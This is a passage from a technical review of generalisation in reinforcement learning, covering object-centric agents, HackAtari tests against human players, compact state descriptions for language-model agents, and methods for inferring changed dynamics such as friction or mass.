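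Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA in Safety Gym, a set of simulated 3D rooms in which the agent steers towards a goal or presses a button among obstacles. Across eight tasks with three runs each, STICA's average return was 11.9, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, a strong agent that represents the whole scene at once. STICA had the highest return in six tasks, tied in one, and did worse in the simplest, where it scored 13.6 and DreamerV3 scored 19.1. In a second benchmark, STICA pushed the right object to its destination in 33 per cent of episodes, compared with 16 per cent for the next best agent.

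Nishimoto and Matsubara also tested the agent with parts removed on two of the button tasks. Switching off the causal attention lowered performance substantially. Dividing the scene into objects, without the other components, improved performance only slightly. With causal attention on, the network that estimates future reward attended almost only to the target.

Nishimoto and Matsubara use "causality" to mean dependence between tokens and say that they don't mean causal inference, so their scores don't identify causes. The scores come from the same training experience as the policy, so an opponent whose position predicts the right move could receive a high score. All the tests used the agents' training tasks, with objects in new places.

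They also left out two tasks in which the target is the object that differs from the rest, because these didn't suit causal attention. The target in the Safety Gym tasks has its own colour, so its slot alone can be enough to identify it as relevant, whereas an odd one out can be identified only by comparing it with the other objects.

### Full and compact descriptions for language-model agents

In the experiments so far, the filter stayed in place after training. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, by Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), examines what happens when the discarded information comes back. They used correct examples, not reward, to train language models to carry out chains of 16 operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. Each operation produces a new table, and at every step the model chooses between two possible tool calls.

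The full description shows the contents of every table produced so far. The compact one lists all the tables by name but shows only the contents that the correct next call needs. Nie and colleagues trained models on each description and tested them on both. The results table gives the number of workflows completed out of 50, and an arrow points from the training description to the test description. The smaller model has 1.7 billion parameters and the larger has 8 billion.

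| Model | Full → full | Full → compact | Compact → full | Compact → compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, run 1 | 45 | 24 | 0 | 50 |
| Smaller, run 2 | 49 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Smaller, run 3 | 35 | 46 | 0 | 50 |
| Larger, one run | 50 | 50 | 0 | 49 |

Models trained on compact descriptions were almost perfect when tested on them but never completed a workflow when given full ones, so leaving information out during training had not taught them to ignore it.

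The compact description also shows which tables are relevant, because it selects the visible tables according to the correct next call. To see how much this helps, Nie and colleagues added a hint naming the relevant tables to both the full and compact descriptions. They tested a small model, trained on four-step workflows with full descriptions, on 20 workflows of 16 steps. The hint raised the number completed from 0 to 7 with full descriptions and from 17 to 19 with compact ones. They conclude that the relevance information explains only part of the compact description's advantage, and they don't estimate how much. The rest could come from the length of the text or the position of the useful part.

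A filter that doesn't use the answer led to the same problem. When the description showed only the two most recent tables, models trained on it completed 38, 44 and 43 of 50 workflows in three runs. Given full descriptions, the same models completed 2 in every run. Mixing full and compact descriptions in training didn't solve the problem in a small trial. The model completed all ten workflows with compact descriptions and one with full ones.

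The effect depends on the task. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, Nie and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters and constructed the compact descriptions differently. Here it was the models trained on full descriptions that had trouble switching to the other kind. Over 30 test episodes, they completed 7 with full descriptions and none with compact ones. The models trained on compact descriptions completed 8 with full descriptions and 6 with compact ones.

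### Programs that decide what to keep

Chittepu and colleagues avoid retraining the policy. A language-model agent normally receives the entire history of its observations and actions at every step. They replace the history with a short state sₜ, which a program φ updates after each step:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

where oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ the last action. A second language model proposes changes to the program. The search prefers programs that produce short states, provided that the agent's success in training stays within 10 per cent of its success with the full history. The agent doesn't have to choose the same actions as before.

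They searched for a separate program for each of six kinds of household task in the text simulation ALFWorld and each of four kinds of task in ScienceWorld. The table shows four of these. Text length is the average number of tokens (pieces of words) that the agent receives per step.

| Task | Success, full history | Success, learned state | Change in text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place (household) | 1.00 | 0.96 | −71% |
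| Classification (science) | 0.50 | 0.44 | −57% |
| Two Objects (household) | 0.90 | 0.86 | −7% |
| Forces (science) | 0.42 | 0.75 | +5% |

Forces was the only task where the search found no compression. Its program stores the last 40 steps, which is the whole history because episodes last at most 40 steps. The higher success rate is therefore due to chance. The scores of the agent with the full history varied widely across three runs (0.42, 0.92 and 0.58). The program for Two Objects also stores recent history. A longer search might find shorter states for these tasks.

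Across all ten kinds of task and three runs, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the learned states than with the full history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keeping only the most recent steps that fit in the same amount of text gave a success rate 10 points lower than the learned states did, so the choice of information mattered as well as its amount.

Chittepu and colleagues hid one group of entries at a time to find out which ones the agent needed. Hiding the record of progress lowered success by 36 points on average, while hiding the goal had no measurable effect because the agent's instructions already included it. In one household task, the agent must clean an object and put it away. The agent never mentioned the entry that records which objects are clean, but hiding that entry lowered success from 0.73 to 0.04 because the agent kept cleaning the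 same object.

The programs also worked in rooms that the search had not used, which is some evidence that this kind of filter can generalise. Success was 1.5 points higher than with the full history in familiar rooms and 1.5 points lower in new ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. A different language model using the same household programs also succeeded about as often as it did with its full history. Chittepu and colleagues warn that such transfer isn't guaranteed, because another model may need information that the first could do without.

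The new rooms had the same rules and described events in the same way. The programs recognise events by fixed phrases such as "you arrive at", so a change of wording alone could make them miss an event. An agent without the full history would then have no other record of the event.

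## Tests under changed dynamics

Most of the tests described so far changed the environment's layout or appearance but not its rules. Tests that change the rules are harder to interpret. If a trained agent scores lower under new rules, it may have relied on a shortcut that no longer works. But the new rules may also have made the task harder, in which case an agent without any shortcut would score lower too.

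### What a fair test needs

A fair test must break the relation that the suspected shortcut depends on without making the task harder. Freezing the opponent in Pong breaks the relation, but showing that the game is no harder requires a reference group whose scores do not drop.

In the 2025 HackAtari study, Blüml and colleagues test agents on simplifications, which they define as changes to a game after which people score at least as well as before. They point out that earlier tests often made games more complicated.

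Agents trained on the altered game from the start can also serve as a reference. Delfosse and colleagues used both these agents and human players in the first HackAtari paper. Their PPO agents trained for 10 million frames, and at least three people played each game. The table adds four games to the Freeway, Kangaroo and Pong results given earlier.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original → altered |
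|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, results from both people and agents suggest that the altered game is about as easy as the original or easier. The results differ in Boxing and Donkey Kong, so the same change can affect difficulty differently for people and agents. People boxed worse with one arm, but agents trained with one arm did almost as well as agents with two. In Donkey Kong without barrels, people could walk safely to the end of the level, while agents trained on that version scored nothing. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the original agents had never reached the end of the level in training and so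 had never received the reward for it.

### Schema Networks

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of this kind with entity inputs. The test used Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The system learns rules for what happens in the game and plans its actions with them, rather than learning a policy.

The input lists every pixel of every object as a separate entity, with a position and one of 53 labels, such as "ball" or a particular part of the paddle. A learned rule, called a schema, has a set of conditions and one prediction. For example, a rule could predict a reward when the ball is next to a brick. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the rules that predict a certain position for an entity, the entity will be there at the next step if

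OR(φ₁, φ₂, …, Λ) = 1

Each φ equals 1 only when all its conditions hold. Λ equals 1 when the entity is already there and no rule predicts that it will move.

The learning algorithm adds one rule at a time. Each new rule must make no false predictions on the training data and explain some events that the earlier rules missed. The algorithm then removes any unnecessary conditions from the rule. To choose actions, the planner finds the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. It then avoids as many penalties as it can.

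The designers built in a good deal of knowledge:

- A separate vision system finds and tracks the entities.
- Entities stay where they are unless a rule moves them.
- The same rules apply to all entities, everywhere on the screen and at all times.
- Only an entity's own attributes, those of its neighbours within a fixed radius, and the agent's action can affect what happens to it.
- The game contains no randomness.

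With a small radius, the assumption about neighbours would rule out the shortcut in Pong, because the opponent's paddle is too far away to appear in any rule about the ball when the ball approaches the agent. But the system could not learn how the opponent moves, because the opponent reacts to a ball that is usually far away.

Kansky and colleagues compared the system with A3C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on four altered versions of Breakout. The first raised the paddle by a few pixels, and the second added a wall in the middle of the screen. In the third, the agent had to hit a group of bricks that reappeared in random places. The fourth had no bricks, and the agent had to keep three balls in play. One version of A3C received only the image, while the other also received image layers that marked the type of each object and the parts of the paddle.

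| Version | A3C, image | A3C, image and entities | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Higher paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Middle wall | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Schema Networks did better than A3C in every version. Entity information helped A3C with the higher paddle and the three balls but not with the wall or the moving target, so the type of input explains only part of the difference. The learned rules and the planner probably explain much of the rest.

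The comparison includes no human players and no agents trained on the altered versions. Schema Networks' scores provide a partial reference, since they suggest that the higher paddle and the wall make the game no harder for a player who knows the rules. But without A3C's score on standard Breakout, we can't tell how much of its poor performance came from the changes and how much from poor learning. A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari studies commonly use.

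In another experiment, Kansky and colleagues tested whether the systems had learned what causes reward. Six colours of brick added a point to the score and two subtracted one. The colours were mixed at random in training, but in the test all the bricks that subtracted a point were on one side. Schema Networks aimed for the other side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C averaged 1.6 with entity information and −3.8 without it.

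These tests mostly changed the layout. According to Kansky and colleagues, all the versions share the same dynamics, which is why rules learned in one version can work in the others. If the ball moved differently, some of those rules would be wrong.

### The HackAtari study

In 2025, Blüml and colleagues included changes to the dynamics and covered many more games. HackAtari by then contained more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, and they tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Six algorithms learned from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. Several entity-based agents, all trained with PPO, received object lists, relations between objects, or images masked to show only the objects. Agents usually trained on 200 million frames of the original game, but those with masked images trained on only 40 million. Each agent then played 30 test games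 per version with no further training.

For the comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues measured the change in performance as

[(altered score − random altered score) − (original score − random original score)] / |original score − random original score|

where the random scores come from an agent that acts at random. In Freeway with all the cars stopped, PPO's score fell from 31 to 7.6. Random play scored 0 in the original and 0.5 in the altered game, so the change was −77 per cent. People went from 17.7 to 35.8, a change of +99 per cent.

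The human study used 15 games with one variation each. Blüml and colleagues recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform, and did not seek expert players. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Participants received £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 for high scores. The paper reports that 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, but elsewhere it gives the number as 134.

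People improved in 13 of the 15 games, and improved a lot in 11 of them. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Performance dropped severely for all the pixel-based agents in most of the 15 games. IMPALA did best of these agents but still lost more than half its performance in 10 games. The table gives scores for seven games.

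| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| River Raid, restricted shooting | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
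| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations because they expected people to cope with them and had seen most agents lose performance on them. The results therefore show that such failures occur in many games, but not how often an arbitrary change would cause one.

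The measure also compares each player only with itself. In the altered Space Invaders, IMPALA scored almost 30 times as much as people did, yet its change was −29 per cent and theirs was +61 per cent. A change in scoring can also distort the measure. In the altered Asterix, the player controls a different character, Obelix. People's scores rose from 1,358 to 20,384, but random play also earned about nine times as much as before. Subtracting the random score doesn't correct for points that are easier to earn or worth more.

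### Does a lower score reveal a shortcut?

Blüml and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that the agents consistently learned shortcuts. That interpretation is well supported in Pong, where other experiments had already identified the spurious feature. In several other games, different explanations are at least as plausible.

The red paddle and ball in Breakout changed only the display, so PPO's collapse shows that it was sensitive to colour but doesn't show how it would handle new dynamics. In Seaquest without enemies, agents that had earned their points by shooting had nothing to shoot and scored zero. People found another way to score, which suggests that the agents had never learned the rest of the game. That is a serious limitation but not a spurious correlation. The same applies to Kangaroo without monkeys, where agents had earned points by punching.

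The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while the original program runs. Delfosse and colleagues found that Pong stores the opponent's position in two places. If they changed one, the program overwrote the new value at the next step without using it, so they had to change the other. These changes can create states that the original game never reaches, and a neural network may fail on such a state simply because it is unfamiliar.

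This matters less in Pong than in some other games, because the motionless opponent is still in an ordinary position. Removing the mountains from the shooting game StarGunner, for example, changes how every frame looks. The human players' scores at least show that the altered games were still playable. Agents trained on the altered versions are a stronger check, because they show that the same type of network can handle those states. The 2025 study does not include such agents for its 15 games.

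### What people brought to the test

People already knew things that helped them play, such as that a stopped car is less dangerous than a moving one, whereas the agents had trained only on the original game. A rise in people's scores therefore shows that a change makes the game easier for people, but not that a learner with only the agent's experience could play the changed game well.

People also had advantages during the test. They could keep learning for 15 minutes in the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. They may also have known what to expect, since the sample instruction page for Freeway includes the sentence "All cars are stopped." Because everyone played the original game first, some of the improvement could come from practice. A group that kept playing the original would have shown how much practice contributed. Tiredness has the opposite effect, and Blüml and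 colleagues suggest it as one reason for the lower scores in Ms. Pac-Man.

The evidence for any single game is limited because only about nine people played each one. In Breakout, for example, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for people's scores overlapped, at 3 to 14 in the original and 4 to 19 in the altered version. The overall pattern is much more convincing because people improved in many games.

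The study's most important limitation is that each agent trained on only one version of each game. Such training doesn't discourage shortcuts, so failures after a change are unsurprising. The study is strong evidence against assuming that a high score in one version shows a sound policy, but it doesn't show how agents trained on several variations would perform on others. Researchers could test this with HackAtari, although Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to its particular changes as the benchmark becomes popular.

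### Why some entity-based agents did better

The entity-based agents coped with new colours but not with most changes to gameplay. SCoBots, the decision-tree agents that had exposed the shortcut in Pong, did best, losing less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games.

Several differences could explain this advantage. SCoBots use relations such as distances between objects, which are invariant to shifts of the whole scene. A person can also prune a SCoBot's inputs before training, as in the repair of the Pong agent. The decision tree may also help, because a tree that checks whether a distance is greater than 10 treats 11 and 100 alike, whereas a neural network may respond unpredictably to a value far outside its training range.

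The study does not vary these properties one at a time, so it cannot show that invariance caused the result. A cleaner test would keep the network and training the same and change only how the input describes the objects.

The results for IMPALA also show that an agent can do comparatively well without entity inputs. It still scored above expert human level on average over all 32 variations. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its off-policy learning, more varied data and smoother updates may have helped. The role of its network is unclear, because only IMPALA used a more complex network according to the main text, but the PPO agents used one of the same style according to the appendix.

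### Absolute and relative coordinates on the same benchmark

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, come close to running the cleaner test. They trained two kinds of network on object lists: a Transformer and an ordinary network that reads the list as one long vector. Each received either absolute coordinates or coordinates relative to an anchor, usually the object the player controls. For the relative version, they subtracted the anchor's position and velocity from those of every object and left the rest of the agent unchanged.

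Each agent trained on 13 original Atari games, with 40 million frames and five training runs per game. The tests used one HackAtari variation for each of ten games. The tests also shifted the whole scene on the screen and shuffled the object list. The table shows how much of its performance each agent lost, with performance measured from the lowest possible score in each game.

| Input and network | Altered games | Shifted scene | Shuffled list |
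|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, ordinary network | 62% | 44% | 85–93% |
| Absolute, Transformer | 30% | 50% | about 0 |
| Relative, ordinary network | 7% | 5% | 85–93% |
| Relative, Transformer | 4% | about 1% | about 0 |
| Pixels | 7% | 88% | not applicable |

Relative coordinates did well in the shifted scene by design, as distances did in the FourRooms experiment. The Transformer is also unaffected by shuffling by design. The altered games are more informative because most of their changes are not simple shifts or reorderings. However, most of these variations were not among the 15 in the human study, and they hurt pixel-based PPO much less, so the average losses in the two studies are not comparable.

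Results for individual games show where relative coordinates helped.

| Game and change | Relative, Transformer | Relative, ordinary | Absolute, Transformer | Absolute, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent missing from list | 13 → 14 | 18 → 18 | 18 → −20 | 18 → −19 |
| Breakout, ball pulled downwards | 330 → 277 | 193 → 213 | 323 → 273 | 131 → 155 |
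| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,449 → 214 | 3,643 → 241 | 217 → 413 | 2,399 → 128 |

In Pong, the agents with relative coordinates did not need the opponent. Relative coordinates allow a policy to follow the opponent, as shown earlier, but they can evidently affect which of the equally successful rules an agent learns. However, this variation does not change the dynamics. Derstroff and colleagues did not report results against an opponent that stands still.

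The Freeway and Breakout tests changed the games' dynamics. In Freeway, relative coordinates prevented a large loss of score when the cars stopped. They made little difference in Breakout when a downward pull changed the ball's path, and the two Transformers lost almost the same share of their scores. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, both agents with relative coordinates lost more than 90 per cent of their scores. The new maze is not a shifted copy of the old one, so invariance to shifts offers no protection. Derstroff and colleagues did not test people on the altered games, or agents trained on them, so their results don't show whether any of the changes made a game harder.

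Their study also raises doubts about whether invariance itself explains the benefit. They built a game called Tag, in which the agent must catch a moving target among five distractors, and trained the Transformer with different anchors. The agent made 22.4 catches in 500 steps with the player as the anchor, 1.4 with a fixed landmark as the anchor, and 1.8 with absolute coordinates. Coordinates relative to the landmark are just as invariant as coordinates relative to the player when the whole scene, including the landmark, shifts. The improvement in Tag therefore came from describing the scene relative to an object that mattered for the agent's decision. These scores measure how well the agents learned the original game, so they don't show whether the choice of anchor has the same effect on robustness.

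## When new dynamics change the right action

In Breakout, a downward pull on the ball changes where it will land, so the same ball position and velocity can require a different paddle position. The agent has to respond to this change, whereas in Pong it can ignore the fact that the opponent is standing still.

### Two kinds of change

Suppose the observation contains everything about the state except the context c. A change in dynamics is rule-preserving if some policy that uses only the current observation is optimal in every context. It is rule-changing if, for some observation o, no single action is optimal in every context. A policy that uses only the current observation takes the same action at o in every context, so it is suboptimal in at least one context where the agent reaches o.

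The guarantees for invariant representations given earlier don't cover rule-changing dynamics, because they assume either shared hidden dynamics or unchanged best actions.

Changing the same physical parameter can alter the right action in one task but not in another. When Sonar and colleagues increased the friction of a door hinge, pulling with the robot's hook still worked reliably. But a change in road friction affects when a driver has to brake.

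### Braking on a dry and an icy road

A car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the agent should stop as close to it as possible without hitting it. Full braking slows the car by μg, where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

D = v² / (2μg)

The braking distance from 20 m/s is 25.5 metres on a dry road with friction coefficient μ = 0.8 and 101.9 metres on ice with μ = 0.2. With the obstacle 100 metres away, the agent should keep driving on the dry road but already be braking on the ice. If the observation contains only the gap and the speed, it is identical in both cases.

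| Gap at which the car brakes | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5 m | stops at the obstacle | hits it at 17.3 m/s |
| 60 m | stops 34.5 m short | hits it at 12.8 m/s |
| 101.9 m | stops 76.4 m short | stops at the obstacle |

No row is right on both surfaces. But dividing the gap d by the stopping distance gives

d / D = 2μgd / v²

and the rule "brake when this ratio falls to 1" is right on both. A gap of 51 metres gives a ratio of 2 on the dry road and 0.5 on ice. The ratio is invariant in the statistical sense, since it has the same relation to the best action in every context. It achieves this by including the friction, not by discarding it.

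Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, applies this idea to control problems in general. The theorem, a result from physics, lets us rewrite a relation between physical quantities in terms of combinations that have no units. Girard shows that a policy computed for one system transfers exactly to another if these combinations have the same values in both and the inputs and outputs are rescaled. For the braking car, the gap, the speed and the available deceleration μg form only one such combination, μgd/v², which is half the ratio above.

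Most pairs of systems match only roughly. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (2025) tests rescaling on policies already trained by standard algorithms, using a simulated running robot and a physical pendulum. The rescaled policies consistently worked in a wider range of contexts than the unchanged ones.

To compute the ratio, the agent needs to know μ, which it may not be able to infer from its past experience. If the car has only braked gently, at 1 metre per second squared, it has slowed equally on both surfaces, because tyres can deliver that much even on ice. Full braking for a tenth of a second would reduce the speed by 0.78 metres per second on the dry road and by 0.20 on ice, which is enough to tell them apart. The estimate also has to be accurate. An agent that takes the friction of the ice to be 0.22 instead of 0.2 starts braking 92.7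 metres from the obstacle and hits it at 6 metres per second.

### Discarding, inferring or receiving the context

An agent that discards the context can't be misled by a wrong estimate of it. If the change is rule-preserving, the agent also loses nothing by discarding the context, and it has one fewer input that could become a shortcut, as the environment's number could in the pole-balancing experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

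Even when the change alters the best rule, a cautious compromise may be good enough. *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the usual objective as maximizing expected return averaged over contexts. Suppose all crashes are equally bad, and one crash is as bad as stopping a total of 10,000 metres too early. Under this objective, the best rule that ignores friction is to brake at 101.9 metres whenever the chance of ice is above about 1 in 130. The car often stops much too early, but it never crashes on either surface.

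Inferring the context from recent history helps because designers can't list or measure everything that may change. Different causes can also have the same effect. Worn brakes and an icy road both lengthen the stopping distance, and the agent only needs to know how quickly it can stop. An agent that keeps updating its estimate can also respond when the road surface changes during a journey.

An agent that receives the context from outside knows it before its first action. Inferring the context takes time, and the actions that reveal it may be dangerous. A driver who hears a radio warning about ice doesn't need to discover the ice by braking. A direct measurement also separates the context from accidental patterns in the agent's history, though someone has to know what to measure.

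### Agents with memory

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, tested inference on three simulated robots. Their agents first learn from recorded movements without rewards. At test time, the agents receive a sample of records labelled with rewards for a new task, such as walking or jumping, and must produce a policy without further training. In place of a complete state, they use a recurrent network's summary of the last 32 observations and actions.

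In training, the robots' mass and joint damping (resistance to movement) were 0.5 or 1.5 times their normal values. The tests used normal values, which lie within the training range, and doubled values, which lie outside it. The observations did not include mass or damping. The table gives average scores over four tasks and five training runs. The reference agent has no memory but trained under the test dynamics.

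| Robot and test dynamics | No memory | Last four steps as input | Recurrent memory | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, normal | 476 | 156 | 453 | 474 |
| Quadruped, normal | 551 | 394 | 767 | 729 |
| Walker, normal | 637 | 603 | 635 | 637 |
| Cheetah, doubled | 369 | 178 | 586 | 516 |
| Quadruped, doubled | 333 | 263 | 704 | slightly below 704 |
| Walker, doubled | 316 | 463 | 478 | 555 |

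The performance gap between the agent without memory and the reference agent roughly measures how much the context matters. For Cheetah and Walker under normal dynamics, an agent that ignored the context did as well as a specialist. Under doubled dynamics, the gap was much larger, and adding memory closed most or all of it.

The reference agent is not an upper limit, since the agent with memory sometimes beat it. Jeen and colleagues suspect that the reference agent's training data were poorer, because the exploring robot struggled to reach varied states with doubled mass and damping.

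An agent given its last four steps directly did worse than one with no memory in five of the six tests, so access to history is not enough. The cloned policies described earlier used the previous action as a shortcut. This agent may have done something similar, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The training data came from an algorithm that seeks unfamiliar states. Jeen and colleagues expect their method to struggle when the data don't reveal the dynamics, as might happen with a robot whose movement is restricted. The car that has only braked gently has the same problem.

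Bobrin and Zisman (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found that when a single agent from the same family learns from several kinds of dynamics, its internal codes for the corresponding policies interfere with one another. They added a Transformer that estimates the context from history, and gave each kind of dynamics its own region in the space of policy codes. Returns under changed dynamics were up to twice those of earlier methods. In tests by Jeen and colleagues, however, Transformers lowered performance, and training collapsed when both halves of the model used them.

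### A learned map of dynamics

An inferred context need not be an estimate of any physical parameter. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, train an encoder that turns a short window of recent states and actions, typically 50 steps, into a code z, which the policy receives along with the current state. The encoder learns partly by helping to predict the next state. It also learns from a contrastive loss, which for two windows i and j recorded under the same dynamics is

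−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/λ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/λ) ]

where sim measures how similar two codes are, λ is a constant, and the sum runs over the other windows in the batch. The loss is small when windows from the same dynamics have similar codes and windows from different dynamics do not. Training therefore requires knowing which windows share the same dynamics, but not the values of the parameters.

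The theory behind the method bounds how much return the agent can lose under new dynamics. The bound is tighter when small changes in the agent's experience produce small changes in the code. But an encoder could meet that condition by giving every window the same code, which would discard the context. The contrastive loss prevents this by pushing the codes for different dynamics apart. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with a constraint that only enforced smoothness, the score of a four-legged robot called Ant rose from 5,184 to 5,538 within the training range but fell from 4,789 to 2,612 when its joint damping was 2.2 times normal.

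Their main experiment compares all three approaches. One agent trained on varied dynamics without information about the context. A second received the true physical parameters. Two more inferred a code from history. One of these learned to reproduce the code that the second agent computed from the parameters, and the other used the learned map. In the table, arrows point from the score under normal dynamics to the score with one property outside its training range.

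| Robot and change | Context discarded | True parameters given | Parameter code inferred | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half mass | 3,011 → 778 | 2,545 → 625 | 3,102 → 3,092 | 3,434 → 3,154 |
| Hopper, double mass | 3,011 → 809 | 2,545 → 2,747 | 3,102 → 563 | 3,434 → 1,349 |
| HalfCheetah, double mass | 5,753 → 3,705 | 9,589 → 5,676 | 9,281 → 5,615 | 8,022 → 5,284 |
| Walker2d, 2.2 × damping | 4,696 → 4,651 | 3,389 → 4,237 | 4,139 → 4,096 | 5,320 → 5,349 |
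| Ant, 2.2 × damping | 3,909 → 4,228 | 3,182 → 3,122 | 1,033 → 666 | 4,804 → 4,789 |

The learned map had the highest score in three of the five changed settings. In the two damping tests, though, the score of the agent that discarded the context barely fell or improved. The learned map already led under normal dynamics, so its lead in these tests is weak evidence that it adapts better. The changes in mass are more informative, but their results are mixed. Inferring the context worked far better than using the true parameters when Hopper's mass was halved, and worse when it was doubled. All scores are averages of five runs, reported without a measure of spread, so small differences mean little.

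Xu and colleagues also disabled one joint partway through an episode, a change that no setting of the physical parameters describes. The agent with the learned map then scored highest on Hopper and Walker2d. But the agent with the true parameters scored highest on HalfCheetah (2,913, compared with 2,071 for the learned map), and the agent without any context scored highest on Ant (1,533, compared with 1,003). They suggest that the map's smoothness lowers the score on HalfCheetah, because running fast requires abrupt reactions.

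An encoder trained with varied mass but fixed damping provides further evidence for inferring effects rather than parameters. It still arranged new damping values in order, presumably because higher mass and higher damping both make the robot harder to move. This worked only if the training variations affected movement strongly enough. An encoder trained on weak effects could not represent much stronger ones.

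### Transition parameters as an input

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, give the agent the true parameters in a task where the best route clearly depends on the dynamics. The agent crosses a three-by-four grid towards a reward of +1, which is next to a cell with a penalty of −1. It moves in the intended direction with a certain probability and otherwise slips sideways. The shortest route is best when slips are rare, even though it passes the penalty, but a longer and safer route is better when they are common.

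Successor features are predictions of how much of each reward-related feature the agent will collect in future. They allow an agent to evaluate a new reward without relearning, but the usual version assumes fixed dynamics. Nikulski and colleagues describe the dynamics by weights as well. For example, moving as intended 80 per cent of the time is an equal mixture of the dynamics at 65 and 95 per cent. With reward weights w and transition weights p, the value of an action is

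Q = pᵀ τ(s, a) w

where τ is the learned table of predictions for a reference policy, which the method also takes as an input.

They trained the agent on four environments, combining success probabilities of 65 and 95 per cent with two costs per step. They tested it on a grid of 620 combinations of probability and cost in or near the training range, giving it the true weights each time. The agent chose the best action in 93.6 per cent of states. An earlier method that trained on the same four environments, but received only the reward weights, did so in 86.7 per cent.

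That difference averages less than one cell of the grid. However, the earlier method predicted values most accurately at a success probability slightly below 80 per cent, close to the average of its training environments. It had learned a compromise between the two kinds of dynamics, much like the car that always brakes at 60 metres.

Nikulski and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return the agent loses when it reuses policies from other dynamics. The bound's term for mismatched dynamics grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), which is a factor of a thousand when the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the bound guarantees little unless the dynamics are very similar. The method also needs a suitable description of the dynamics in advance. The main experiment supplied this description and the exact weights, so it shows the benefit of knowing the context but doesn't test how hard the context is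 to find.

### Aligning histories across simulators

Moving a policy from a simulator to the real world usually changes both appearance and dynamics. In *BIFROST*, Deng and Hanna (2026) train one history encoder for both environments. They record trajectories in the target environment, set the simulator to the same visible starting arrangement, and replay the same actions in it. The encoder learns to map the paired histories to codes that predict the same rewards and similar next codes. They then train the policy on these codes, using only the simulator.

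The method approximates a distance between a state s₁ in one environment and a state s₂ in the other:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { |R₁(s₁, a) − R₂(s₂, a)| + γW(P₁(· | s₁, a), P₂(· | s₂, a)) }

where W measures how far apart the two distributions of next states are, using d itself as the measure. Two states are close if every action has similar consequences in both, and their best achievable returns can then differ by at most d.

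Deng and Hanna tested this on agents that navigate a maze using images. With a view from above, the simulators differed mainly in appearance, and their method succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 per cent for a method that adapts to appearance and dynamics separately. With a forward-facing camera and a larger difference in dynamics, their method succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts, the separate method in 34 per cent, and the best other method in 37 per cent. The second test also hid more of the maze, so the dynamics may not explain the whole difference. On a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, their method succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 42 per cent for the separate method and 18 per cent for a policy transferred without adaptation. The policy had not trained on the real arm, but the encoder had used 200 recorded trajectories from it.

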